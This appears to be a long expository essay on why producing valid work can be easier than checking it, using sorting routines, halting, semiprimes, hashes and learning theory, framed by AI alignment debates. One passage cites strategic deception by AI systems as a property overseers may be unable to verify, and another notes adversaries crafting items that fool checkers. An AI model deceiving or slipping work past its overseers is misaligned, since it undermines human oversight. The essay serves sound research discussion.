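# Why generation can be easier than validation

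## What it means to produce work and to check it

Generation means producing an item of one's own choosing that has a required property. Validation means deciding whether an item that someone else supplied has that property. Validation is easier for puzzles, equations and many consumer goods, and people who write about computing, mathematics and artificial intelligence often hold that it is easier in general. For other kinds of work, generation can be easier, because a producer can keep to methods she understands while a checker has to judge whatever the producer submits.

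Suppose a programmer needs a routine that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order. She uses her usual method, which goes through the list from left to right and moves each number back to its place among the numbers before it. After every step, the numbers covered so far are in order, so the whole list is in order at the end. She knows the routine works because she chose a design whose correctness she can see.

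Then a stranger hands her another routine for the same job. It has two loops, one inside the other, and both run over the entire list. Whenever the number at the outer loop's position is smaller than the number at the inner loop's position, the routine swaps them. It sorts every list correctly, although on a first reading it looks wrong because it seems to push large numbers toward the front. Given 2, 3, 1, the first pass of the outer loop leaves 3, 2, 1, the second leaves 2, 3, 1 and the third leaves 1, 2, 3. A nearly identical routine, in which the inner loop starts one place past the outer loop's position, sorts the list backwards. A single test run would expose that error, but it couldn't show whether the stranger's routine works on every list. Working that out may take her longer than writing her own routine did.

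Some notation makes the difference exact. Let *D*, the domain, be all the items that could be submitted, good and bad. In the sorting example, *D* is every program that someone might submit as a sorting routine. Let *P* be the required property, so that *P*(*x*) is true when item *x* has it. Here, *P*(*x*) means that, given any list of numbers, *x* returns the same numbers in ascending order. Let *S*, the understood subset, be the items in *D* that a given person or program can reliably judge. *S* differs between programmers, and it grows when a programmer learns a technique or gets a better tool.

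Generation then means outputting any one *x* for which *P*(*x*) is true, and she may take it from *S*. Validation means deciding *P*(*x*) for an *x* that someone else picked from *D*. If that *x* lies in *S*, she can judge it. If it lies outside *S*, she can study it until she understands it, reject it and risk a false rejection (turning away an item that has the property), or accept it and risk a false acceptance (letting through an item that lacks it). She may see only one item in a day, but she does not choose it, so she has to be ready for arbitrary input, meaning an item from anywhere in *D*.

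### The claim as a 2024 comment states it

The argument in this form comes from a June 2024 comment on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers use. The comment appears under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), where John Wentworth tries to locate his main disagreement with Paul Christiano. Both men work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The commenter wrote that generation "can be easier" than validation because a producer can "stay within a subset of the domain that you understand well", whereas a checker may face all kinds of strange inputs. Someone else in the thread added that you control how you generate things but not how others do, so their work can expose you to things you don't know how to handle.

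Generation can be easier than validation, but it is not always. The advantage depends on *S* containing at least one valid item that the producer can find. Someone who has never programmed has no sorting routine in her understood subset, so the freedom to stay inside it does not help her produce one. The advantage also depends on *D* containing items that the checker cannot judge. If she can judge everything that might arrive, having to handle arbitrary input puts her at no disadvantage.

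Another commenter doubted that the comparison was fair, because Wentworth's side compares making a simple thing with verifying all possible things, while Christiano's side compares making and evaluating things of the same complexity. This is a good objection, but it narrows the claim without refuting it, since the comparison is like-for-like only when the checker can insist on simple submissions.

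Software engineers often use "verification" for checking that a product meets its written specification and "validation" for checking that it meets its users' needs. Most of the writing on this question ignores the distinction, and the 2024 comment switches from "validation" to "verifying" within a sentence. Here "validation" covers both, so the property *P* has to specify which one is at issue, because an item can meet its specification without doing what the buyer needed.

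### Why checking so often looks easier

There are strong examples of the opposite, where checking work is easier than producing it. Wei's first example, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, is sudoku, where a solver has to try many candidates against the constraints but a checker needs almost no time. The checker only has to check each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes and make sure the printed clues are still in place. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, points out that students can justify a solution to a differential equation by substituting it into the equation, without justifying the technique that led to it. For example, a single differentiation confirms that y = e^(x²) solves dy/dx = 2xy, even though finding that solution takes a method or a lucky guess. Cook also describes multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone for the factors. Recovering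 them is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on using AI to help people evaluate AI, Leike treats it as a general principle that work is easier to check than to produce. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can tell which smartphone they prefer without being able to build one. Leike also concedes exceptions. For example, it is easier to write your own signature than to decide whether a scribble is your signature, because the checker has to consider every possible forger. This is a simpler version of the sorting-routine case.

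*D* and *S* help to explain why validation is easier than generation for sudoku but harder for sorting routines. In sudoku, the domain is every way of filling in the grid, and the same 27 checks work on all of them, so *S* is the whole of *D*. A properly made puzzle also has exactly one valid filling, so the solver gains nothing from being free to choose which item to produce. With sorting routines, a programmer can write any of endlessly many valid ones, but no programmer understands more than a fraction of the programs a validator might be given. As a rough guide, validation is easier where valid items are scarce and one quick test works on the whole domain, and generation is easier where valid items are plentiful and the domain is full of unfamiliar designs.

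Some published examples need care because they count proposing a candidate as generation. Wei lists diets among the tasks that are harder to check than to produce, since anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that benefits a general population would take years. Proposing a diet is not generation in the sense used here, because the proposed diet may not be beneficial. The example is therefore little evidence about whether making a good item is easier than recognising one. Wei's remark about data-processing programs is more relevant. For these, Wei thinks, reading another person's code closely enough to trust it is no quicker than writing your own.

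### P, NP and the problems they leave out

Computer scientists have made part of the intuition precise by sorting yes-or-no problems into classes. The two that matter most here are P and NP, which Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* defines carefully. (The class P is unrelated to the property *P*.) P contains the problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time, meaning that even in the worst case the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems whose yes answers have short certificates that a computer can check efficiently. A certificate is extra evidence that makes a correct answer easier to confirm. For example, if the problem is to decide whether a sudoku of any given size has a solution, a filled grid is the certificate.

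The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem* uses a party to explain the difference between finding an answer and checking one. Suppose you want to find out whether you know anyone there. If your host says that you must know Rose, over by the dessert tray, you can check with one glance. Without the hint, you have to walk around the room looking for someone you recognize.

Every problem in P is also in NP, but it is not known whether every problem in NP is also in P. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) presents the formal conjecture alongside a looser, more intuitive idea, that people can efficiently compute everything they can efficiently verify. Most computer scientists think the two classes differ, according to an Axios report republished as Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), but nobody has proved it. A problem known to be in NP can later turn out to be in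 P. Researchers had known since the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime is in NP, and in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur showed that it is also in P, according to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021).

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced algorithms that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP about how fast the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows. According to Eurasia Review, P versus NP would remain open even if these results hold up. Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the hypothesis and is helping to organise an independent review of the claims, told AFP in an interview published by The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret* that until now the same researchers mostly did both the solving and the verifying. It now looks to him as if AI will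 do much or most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain the results, but only until next year, when AI will have progressed further.

How hard it is to check a piece of work depends heavily on which property is being checked, as an example in Eurasia Review shows. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the map data could easily confirm that the route visited each place once and add up the distances. Confirming that no route was shorter than this same one took researchers until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on a single machine.

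Wentworth pointed out in 2022 that the appeal to NP has a selection effect built into it, because NP contains, by definition, problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, then finding is harder than checking for some problems *where checking is easy*. That is much weaker than "checking is easier than finding", and it leaves open what happens with other problems, such as Wentworth's example of deciding whether a computer program ever halts. The stranger's sorting routine shows the difficulty on a smaller scale. Even if the routine sorts every list, it doesn't come with evidence that it does unless its author supplies some, whereas a filled sudoku grid contains everything needed to check it.

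Much ordinary work does not fit the framework. One commenter in the 2024 thread gave the example of choosing the refrigerator that best serves one's own long-term values, and admitted having no idea how to write a test for that. Another replied that this is a pun on the word "problem", because complexity theory deals with exactly stated tasks. The refrigerator task isn't one, so its difficulty has nothing to do with the amount of computing required. The reply seems right, and it means neither side can use P versus NP to show that delegated work is easy or hard to check.

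### Three claims that pass for one

Much of the argument under Wentworth's post came from people defending different claims in similar words. Wentworth's best guess was that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally "easy" in some sense. He disagreed, using things in his own house as examples. If he thoroughly researched a keyboard, a chair or a water bottle he owned, he wrote, it would usually turn out to be bad in ways he had never noticed and would have paid to fix. Several commenters denied that Christiano believes verification is easy in this sense. One replied that the claim had always been that verification is easier *than generation*, so hidden flaws in a refrigerator are irrelevant unless making a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them.

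"Validation is easy" means that validation takes little effort, while "validation is easier than generation" means only that it takes less effort than generation, and both may take a lot. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, explicitly uses the second sense, calling verification "relatively easy" when it takes less effort than solving the problem. A codebase that took ten years to write and one year to audit would meet that definition, though the audit would still be hard. Checking a short sum is easy, but it saves no effort because doing the sum is also easy.

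Whether people can rely on a check depends on how often it passes bad items or rejects good ones, and on how much harm each mistake does. This is separate from how hard the check is. Proving that the Swedish tour was the shortest was hard, and people can rely on the proof. Checking a chair is easy but less reliable. One commenter noted that anyone can check that a chair holds their weight and feels comfortable, with far less effort than building one would take. Wentworth replied with the example of sore necks. People adjust to an awkward chair or screen without noticing, the pain comes hours later, and even then the cause is not obvious, so a quick check in the shop can miss something the buyer cares about.

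The same weakness affects Wei's claim that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly. A layperson can see that photographs load, but cannot tell whether the site leaks passwords by clicking around.

How much this matters depends on how much harm a false acceptance would do. Wentworth argued that for dangerous AI systems, a single property can block delegation if people's survival depends on it and nobody can verify it. One of his candidates was strategic deception by the system. A different commenter, thinking of code review, was less worried, because a system designed to tolerate errors can survive some of the bugs that good reviewers miss.

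## Computing problems where making an example is easier than checking one

### Programs that halt

Wentworth's 2022 post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives an extreme case in which making an item is easier than checking one. The domain *D* is the set of all computer programs, and the property is halting, meaning that a program eventually stops instead of running forever. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and does nothing else. But no program can correctly decide, for every program someone might submit, whether it halts.

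Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no tester can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts or runs forever. Strachey (1965) gave a version of the proof in a short letter to *The Computer Journal*. If such a tester existed, we could use it to write a program called Contrary, which starts by running the tester on Contrary itself. If the answer is "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops at once. The tester is wrong about Contrary either way, so it can't be right about every program.

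Despite the proof, a checker can still confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. But she doesn't know how long to wait, because a program that has run for a week may stop in the next minute or never. As one commenter on the post pointed out, for any single case, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer, although we may not know which. The proof shows that no one method gives the right answer for every input.

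Rice's theorem extends the result to almost everything a buyer might want to know about a program's behaviour. If a property depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide that property for all programs.

No tool can decide, for every routine, whether it sorts every list correctly. Suppose one could. For any program, you could write a routine that runs the program, discards its output, and then sorts the list by a method you trust. This routine sorts every list correctly if the program halts, but otherwise never reaches the sorting step. You could therefore use the tool to find out whether any given program halts, which no tool can do in every case. The same construction works for other kinds of behaviour, with a small change for properties that a program can have without ever halting.

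In the sorting example, one programmer's experience limited the understood subset *S*. Rice's theorem implies that every program for checking behaviour of this kind has an *S* smaller than *D*, however experienced its programmer is. A better tool can enlarge *S* but can never make it the whole of *D*. The producer doesn't face this limit, because she needs only one program that works.

### How small the hard programs can be

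Even small programs that weren't contrived to be difficult can be hard to check. A Turing machine is a model computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a small table of rules. With five states and two symbols, the table has ten entries. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) examines how long a machine of this size can run on a blank tape before it halts, leaving aside those that never halt.

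In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Anyone can confirm that by running it. To prove that no other five-state machine halts later, researchers had to work out which of the others halt, and that took until 2024. There are about 16.7 trillion possible machines, which the researchers cut to 181,385,789 by removing duplicates and rules that a machine never reaches. They then wrote programs that each settled a large family of machines, but thirteen machines were left over and needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen enters its endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, and the formal proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

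The method fails once the table has two more entries. You can generate a six-state machine that halts by leaving its first rule blank, so that it stops on its first step. But a checker for six-state machines must also handle Antihydra, which in effect starts from 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, to give 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. Antihydra halts only if the odd numbers in this sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance of that at about 4.84 × 10^−224,394,395, but when they wrote, nobody had proved that it never happens.

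In practice, a checker who wanted a halting program could turn Antihydra away with great confidence. What she lacks is a proof.

### Claims about every input

The claim that a program has no flaw applies to every input the program might receive. One counterexample refutes it, but proving it takes an argument that covers all those inputs, and that argument may be very long or still unknown.

Goldbach's 1742 conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, has the same form. Researchers have built a 25-state Turing machine that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts only if it reaches one that is not such a sum. If someone claimed to have found an exception, a computer could check it by trying all the smaller primes. But no run of the machine, however long, could show that there are none.

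Testing every input can be impractical even when the number of inputs is finite. For example, a routine that compares two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. At a billion tests per second, checking them all would take about 585 years. Someone who understands the routine may be able to prove it correct in a few lines, but testing can't make up for a lack of that understanding.

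Questions of this type belong to the complexity class coNP, in which "no" answers have short certificates. *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* gives the example of checking a reduction, a program that translates each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. Deciding whether a reduction is correct for all inputs of a given length is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as anything in coNP, even when simple circuits define the two problems. A single mistranslated input proves a reduction wrong, but there is no known way to give every correct reduction a short certificate of its correctness.

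Commenters on Wentworth's post disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. Another replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty. This is a good reply because it holds both jobs to the same standard.

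The second commenter also argued that security holes in code are usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out, and that people could use AI systems to find them. A third objected that you can keep finding and fixing problems without ever learning that none are left. I think the two were mostly addressing different questions, because there is an easy way to check that a reported flaw is real but not that the code has no flaws. If a search finds nothing, that is evidence of safety only to the extent that such searches usually find the flaws that exist.

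### Numbers that hide their factors

A weakness of the halting example is that the programs that are trivial to write are also trivial to check. A checker can safely accept any program without loops or recursive calls (calls that a routine makes to itself), since it must eventually run out of instructions. One commenter compared the example to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The producer can make a twelve-inch pile, and the checker has trouble only if someone brings her a pile that is 6.0000001 inches tall. If this comparison describes the whole asymmetry, checking is harder only for awkward items that no honest producer needs to submit.

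Another commenter suggested semiprimes, which are products of exactly two primes. A semiprime is easy to make but is itself hard to check. Suppose a producer multiplies the primes 1,009 and 2,003 to get 2,021,027, which she knows is a semiprime because of how she made it. A checker who sees only 2,021,027 can't tell by looking, since 2,049,391 looks similar but is 101 × 103 × 197. The checker can try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on, but will need 169 divisions to reach 1,009, compared with the producer's one multiplication. The checker can then stop, because 2,003 must also be prime. If it had a smaller prime factor, an earlier division would have found it.

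The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. About one in every 2,300 numbers around 1,000 digits long is prime, and primality tests are fast, so a producer can test random numbers of that length until two pass. A checker can quickly establish that their product is not prime and has no small factors, but nobody has published a fast way to tell whether a number the size of that product has two large prime factors or three.

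This is consistent with Cook's example of multiplying two large primes, where checking is easier. The only difference is that the producer in Cook's example submits the two factors, while here the producer knows them but submits just the product.

A third commenter proposed "is this the hash of a prime?" as another property whose easily made examples are hard to check. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input into a string of bits. It is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. Someone can make an example by picking a prime and hashing it. A checker who has only the string can do little except hash one prime after another and look for a match.

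The commenter added a necessary cap on the size of the primes. Without it, nearly every string of a fixed length may be the hash of some prime, so a checker could accept every string. With 256-bit strings and primes below 2^128, there are more than 2^121 primes to try, and fewer than one string in 2^134 is the hash of such a prime.

Proving that an item is invalid is also harder here than with semiprimes. Listing three prime factors of a number proves that it is not a semiprime, but there is no known short proof that no eligible prime hashes to a given string.

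### Solved instances of hard problems

Cryptographers want gaps like these and have studied how to create them. In *On Generating Solved Instances of Computational Problems* (CRYPTO '88), Abadi, Allender and colleagues (1990) asked when a program can produce a problem together with its solution, so that nobody who sees only the problem can find a solution in a reasonable time. They call the solution a witness, and it serves as a certificate.

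One use is proving who you are. A key distributor publishes a logical formula and secretly gives one user an assignment of true and false values that satisfies it. She can later identify herself by showing that she knows such an assignment, without revealing it. She may have no more computing power than the person checking. Her only advantage is that she knows the assignment, perhaps because whoever made the formula built the assignment along with it.

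Abadi and colleagues call a generator *α-invulnerable* if, for every polynomial-time adversary, there are infinitely many problem lengths at which the adversary has at least an *α* probability of failing to find a witness. They don't claim this is enough for practical use, since a key distributor would also want to know which lengths are hard and whether those lengths are usable.

Starting from the solution doesn't guarantee a hard problem. In 3SAT, for example, each clause of a formula contains three variables, any of which may be negated, and at least one of the three entries must be true. A natural generator picks a secret assignment at random, then builds clauses that it satisfies. Any three variables have eight possible patterns of negation, one of which makes the clause false under the secret assignment, so the generator picks at random from the other seven.

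This reveals the secret assignment. Suppose a variable is true in that assignment. Of the seven permitted patterns, four contain the variable unnegated and three contain its negation. Given enough clauses, an adversary can recover each variable's secret value by counting which form appears more often. The generator can even out the counts by requiring every clause to have at least one true and one false entry. Statistics about *pairs* of variables then reveal the assignment, but this attack needs more clauses. A more sophisticated attack breaks a similar generator for the subset-sum problem, where the task is to find numbers from a list that add up to a target.

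So a producer can hold private information and still fail to make a hard item. Some results are positive, though. If any problem in NP has an invulnerable generator, then so does SAT, the general problem of satisfying logical formulas. A generator that works some of the time can also be strengthened by trying to solve the problems it produces and discarding those that are solved.

Nobody has proved that invulnerable generators exist. Their existence would follow from standard assumptions, such as that every polynomial-time factoring algorithm fails on at least a fixed share of the numbers of each length, once the numbers are long enough. If they exist, then P ≠ NP. The reverse may not hold, because Abadi and colleagues construct a hypothetical setting, in which programs can consult a special source of answers, where P ≠ NP but there are no invulnerable generators. The semiprime and hash examples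 are less secure than the halting example because they depend on nobody finding a fast method, whereas the halting result is a theorem.

Finding a witness is also slightly different from validation. Every formula from such a generator has a solution, so a checker who knows where a formula came from can accept it without examining it. Otherwise, she has to decide whether a solution exists. A program that could decide this quickly for every formula could also find a solution quickly, by fixing one variable at a time and checking whether the formula still has a solution. An invulnerable generator for SAT therefore rules out a fast checker that is right about every formula, but not one that is right about most of them.

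Generating examples can also be hard. *The Complexity of Generating Test Instances* (Karg, Köbler and Schuler, 1999) discusses Watanabe's result on generating instances that have certified answers and resemble those a solver will meet in use. For some search problems in NP, this is impossible unless two larger complexity classes, RE and NE, are equal, which is unproved.

*Generating provably solvable instances for testing solvers* (2026) recommends using solved instances to test anything that works like a solver or an optimiser, from a SAT solver to a program that schedules a meditation retreat. If you build a problem around a solution and the solver reports that there isn't one, you know the solver is wrong without needing to check it against a second solver.

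### Objections from the 2022 thread

One commenter complained that *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* changes the meaning of "generate". In its opening paragraph, generating means finding a solution to a given problem. In the halting example, it seems to mean finding a problem that has a given solution, which is usually trivial.

This is right about P versus NP. In the semiprime example, the number would normally be the problem and its factors the solution, so the ease of making semiprimes is no evidence that factoring is easy. But buyers of work often leave the producer free to choose, as someone who orders a sorting routine does. If the buyer instead asks for the factors of one particular number, the producer loses that freedom and the advantage it gave.

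Other commenters thought the halting comparison was unfair because it sets one easy program against a checker for all programs. One wrote that a fair comparison would require the producer to generate *every* program that halts, and that this is also impossible. Another observed that producing a complete list of the items with some property can't be easier than checking such a list, since the checker can produce the list herself and compare the two. This second point is correct, but it applies only to complete lists, which few buyers want.

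A better version of this complaint is that a checker doesn't need a method for all programs either, because she only has to judge the one in front of her. The halting example would then matter only if some particular program were easier to write than to confirm as halting. Semiprimes and hashes meet this condition for other properties, if the usual assumptions about factoring and hashing hold, because the particular item the producer made is hard to check. Also, someone who must check whatever comes in does need something close to a general method, even if she uses it on one item at a time.

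A more technical objection is that verifying can never be harder than generating if the verifier may use any valid proof system. Suppose an algorithm *A* takes any instance of a yes-or-no problem and either finds a proof or reports that none exists. We can then define a new proof system in which every proof is blank and the verifier checks an instance by running *A*. Checking an instance in this system is no harder than generating a proof in the original one.

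The argument is valid, but it requires *A* to handle every instance that anyone might send. Someone who writes one halting program has no such algorithm, and none can exist, because it would decide which programs halt. Even where *A* exists, a checker who runs it does as much work as the producer did, so she is no worse off than the producer but saves nothing by delegating.

Another commenter argued that if generating items is trivial, recognising them must be fairly easy too, because the checker can run the producer's algorithm for a reasonable number of steps and see whether the submitted item turns up. The commenter allowed an exception for algorithms that use randomness. If the producer used *N* random bits and kept them secret, the checker may have to try 2^*N* possibilities. For a quick algorithm, a computer can manage the 1,048,576 runs needed for 20 bits, but not the roughly 10^77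 needed for 256 bits. Picking a single random 1,000-digit number takes about 3,300 bits, so the checker can't feasibly rerun the semiprime generator for every possibility.

Even without randomness, the checker has to know which algorithm the producer used. Her check also recognises only that algorithm's outputs, so if she relies on it she will reject good items made another way. The programmer with the sorting routine is in roughly this position. Knowing her own method well helps her recognise routines that use it, but it doesn't help her with the stranger's two loops.

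Another commenter in the thread asked how a producer knows that her program halts. Either she can prove it, or she followed a process that she trusts. If the proof or the record of the process counts as part of what she made, then checking it is part of generating it and can't be harder. If she keeps it to herself, the checker has to reconstruct it. The commenter mocked keeping it hidden with the claim that 30 is the sum of the prime factors of 221, which is easy to write if you started from 13 and 17, but a reader has to factor 221 to check it. The commenter thought such cases were useless for discussing P versus NP, though not useless in general. I agree, and they are useful elsewhere because outsourced work often arrives without the reasoning behind it.

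### When finding is harder than checking

With programs, generating can also be harder than checking. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compare two kinds of tool. An analyser takes a program and outputs an assertion about it, such as "the result always lies between 1 and 5". A verifier takes a program and an assertion, and outputs either "true" or "don't know".

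You can always turn an analyser into a verifier that proves exactly the same things. The verifier runs the analyser on the program and answers "true" if the output implies the assertion being checked. You can also turn a verifier into an analyser if there are only finitely many possible assertions and the verifier meets some reasonable conditions, such as being able to prove "A and B" whenever it can prove A and B separately. The analyser tries every assertion and returns the strongest one that the verifier accepts.

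With infinitely many assertions, this can fail. Suppose the assertions are "on input 0, this program halts within *n* steps", for each whole number *n*, plus an empty assertion that is true of every program. Each is easy to check, because you can run the program for *n* steps. An analyser with the same power would have to output the exact number of steps for every program that halts on input 0, and the empty assertion for every program that doesn't. This would solve the halting problem, so no such analyser can exist.

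The analyser here doesn't have the freedom that made generation easy in Wentworth's example. It can't choose the program, and it has to find the strongest assertion the verifier could prove. If any true assertion were enough, it could output the empty one every time and never be wrong.

The same is true of reductions, which translate one problem into another. According to *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions*, deciding whether a correct reduction of limited size exists between two given problems is one level harder, in the standard ranking of such questions, than checking a supplied reduction. But if you could choose the two problems yourself, you could choose the same problem twice and submit a reduction that changes nothing.

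### When the checker is at a disadvantage

Validation is harder than generation when items come from outside the subset the checker understands, the producer doesn't share the private information that would make them easy to judge, and refusing an item has a downside. All three conditions must hold together.

If every submitted program is free of loops and recursion, a checker can tell that they all halt, even though halting is undecidable in general. Private information from the producer can also let her judge an item that she otherwise couldn't. Once the producer of 2,021,027 reveals the factor 1,009, she can confirm that the number is a product of two primes with one division and two small primality tests. If the producer of a hash reveals the prime it was computed from, she can check that just as quickly.

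The downside of refusing is easier to overlook. The commenter with the sand pile would respond to a borderline pile by asking for a taller one, and would also send back a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and halts only if one exists. If a checker loses nothing by sending work back and someone can supply a clearer version, she can accept only what she understands, and the items outside *S* do her no harm. She is worse off if a replacement would take months, or if she can't follow the only design that meets her needs.

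Refusing unclear work also protects the checker only if she notices that it is unclear. Another commenter, replying to the sand pile example, said that an adversary would look for items that fool both the checker and her formal test. She would think such an item was in *S*, so she would have no reason to send it back.

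## Learning to produce valid items without learning to recognise them

The halting and semiprime examples specified the property *P* that an item needed. Often people have only some valid items to learn from. A new employee may have to write a report using a folder of reports her manager approved, with no written rule for what makes one acceptable. Learning theorists have studied a simplified version of this problem since the 1960s. In their model, a learner can often produce new valid items even when she can't work out the rule.

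Suppose the items are integers. Let *Z* be the set of all integers and *L*ᵢ the set of integers from −*i* upward, where *i* is zero or any positive integer. For example, *L*₃ contains −3, −2, −1, 0, 1 and so on. The valid items are the members of one of these sets. Someone picks that set as the target and lists its members one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed. She must eventually list every member and never list a number outside the target.

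A producer can output new valid numbers without knowing which set is the target. Every positive integer belongs to every candidate, so she can output any positive integer that isn't on the list yet and always be right, even before she has seen an example. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) uses a similar example in which the cut-off can also be positive, so the producer has to see one number first and then output larger ones.

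### Naming the target

In 1967 Mark Gold asked when a learner can work out what the target is. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) restates his model as a game. An adversary picks the target from a list of candidate sets, called languages in this literature, and starts listing the target's members. After each example, the learner guesses which candidate is the target. She isn't told whether she is right, and she can't ask whether a particular item is valid. She identifies the target "in the limit" if all her guesses are right from some step on, even if she doesn't know when she has reached that step.

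No learner can always do this in the integer example. If she guesses the smallest candidate that fits the examples, she will eventually be right about any cut-off. But if the target is *Z*, lower numbers keep turning up and she never guesses *Z*. If she instead guesses *Z* from the start and the target has a cut-off, no example can prove her wrong, because every number the adversary lists is an integer.

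More complicated strategies fail too, by an argument that Kleinberg and Mullainathan give for a larger collection of sets. The adversary lists 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses *L*₀. He then lists −1 and continues upward from the next positive number until she guesses *L*₁, then adds −2 and continues until she guesses *L*₂, and so on. If she ever fails to make the guess he is waiting for, he keeps listing that set forever and she never identifies it. If she always makes it, he ends up listing every integer, so the target is *Z* and she has guessed wrong infinitely many times. An adversary who knows her method can work all this out beforehand, so he doesn't need to change the target midway.

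In 1980 Dana Angluin characterised the collections in which a learner can succeed. Each candidate *C* must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its members that no smaller candidate inside *C* fully contains. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale of *C*, she can safely guess *C* until an example rules it out, because the target can't be a smaller set inside *C*. The tell-tale of *L*₃ is the number −3. *Z* has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers has a lowest member, so some *L*ᵢ contains the whole set. If you remove *Z* from the candidates, the learner can succeed by always guessing the smallest set that fits the examples.

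A program can identify the target only if tell-tales exist and there is a way to enumerate them, as Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) point out in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*. Every finite collection meets Angluin's condition, but most interesting infinite ones don't. Even the regular languages, the sets that a machine with fixed memory can recognise, fail it.

### A generator for every list of candidates

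Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's game but changed the learner's task. The learner now outputs one item at each step, and succeeds if, from some step on, every output is valid and not yet on the adversary's list. They proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable collection of infinite sets, whatever the target and the order of the examples. A collection is countable if you can arrange its members in a numbered list. The sets must be infinite because the learner would otherwise run out of new items.

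The integer example is easy because all the candidates share infinitely many members. In other collections, the candidates that fit the examples may have nothing in common except the examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe one in which each candidate is an endless sequence of evenly spaced numbers plus any finite set of stray numbers, such as 10, 20, 30 and so on, plus the strays 3 and 47. However many numbers the learner has seen, they could all be strays, so she can't be certain that any number she hasn't seen is valid.

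She can still succeed by taking the two largest numbers so far and adding their difference to the larger one. After seeing 3, 20 and 47, she outputs 74, which is wrong. Once 60 and 80 have appeared, she outputs 100, and from then on she is always right.

That trick works only for this collection. A more general approach is to go down the list of candidates and use each one until an example rules it out, but the learner can get stuck on a wrong candidate. If *Z* comes first and the target is *L*₀, no example ever rules out *Z*, so the learner may output negative numbers forever.

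Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids this by preferring smaller candidates. At step *t* it checks the first *t* candidates and discards any that don't contain every example. A remaining candidate is *critical* if it is a subset of every remaining candidate before it in the list. The algorithm takes the last critical candidate and outputs its first member that the adversary hasn't listed.

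Suppose, for example, that the target is the tenth candidate. The algorithm discards any earlier candidate that lacks a member of the target when that member appears. Any that remain contain the whole target, so the target is critical from then on. Any critical candidate further down the list must lie inside the target. The last critical candidate is therefore the target or a part of it, so all its members are valid.

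Suppose the list runs *Z*, *L*₀, *L*₁, *L*₂, .... At the first step the algorithm considers only *Z*, so it may output −1 when the target is *L*₀. Once it has looked far enough down the list, it uses the smallest candidate that fits the examples, which is *L*₃ if the lowest example is −3. If the target is *Z*, then *L*₃ is the wrong answer to Gold's question, but every number in it is valid.

The guarantee is weaker than the programmer's, because she knew that her sorting routine worked. The learner is right from some step on, but in general she can't tell whether she has reached that step. When she outputs 100 in the example with strays, she can't rule out that 60 and 80 were strays too. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem therefore covers learners who produce valid items without being able to recognise even their own output as valid.

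### Judging a single number

Suppose someone else submits −7 in the integer example, and the learner has to decide whether it is valid. If −7 or anything lower is on the list, then −7 is valid. But if the lowest number so far is −3, the target could be *L*₃, *L*₂₀ or *Z*, so she can't tell whether it includes −7. Her understood subset *S* runs from the lowest example upward, or from 0 if she hasn't seen a negative number. She can produce valid numbers by choosing them from *S*, but she can't confirm that −7 is valid until new examples extend *S* to include it.

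If −7 is valid, it will eventually appear on the list, but nobody can say in advance when. If it is invalid, no example will prove that, because *Z* always remains possible.

She can still be right in the limit if she calls every number invalid until it appears and valid afterwards, because her verdict on any particular number is then wrong for only finitely many steps. The same rule works for every collection, so checking a single item is also always possible by the lenient standard that Kleinberg and Mullainathan use for generators. The two jobs still differ in the integer example, because the producer is right immediately, while no checker can guarantee a correct verdict on −7 by any particular step.

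### Judging everything a producer might output

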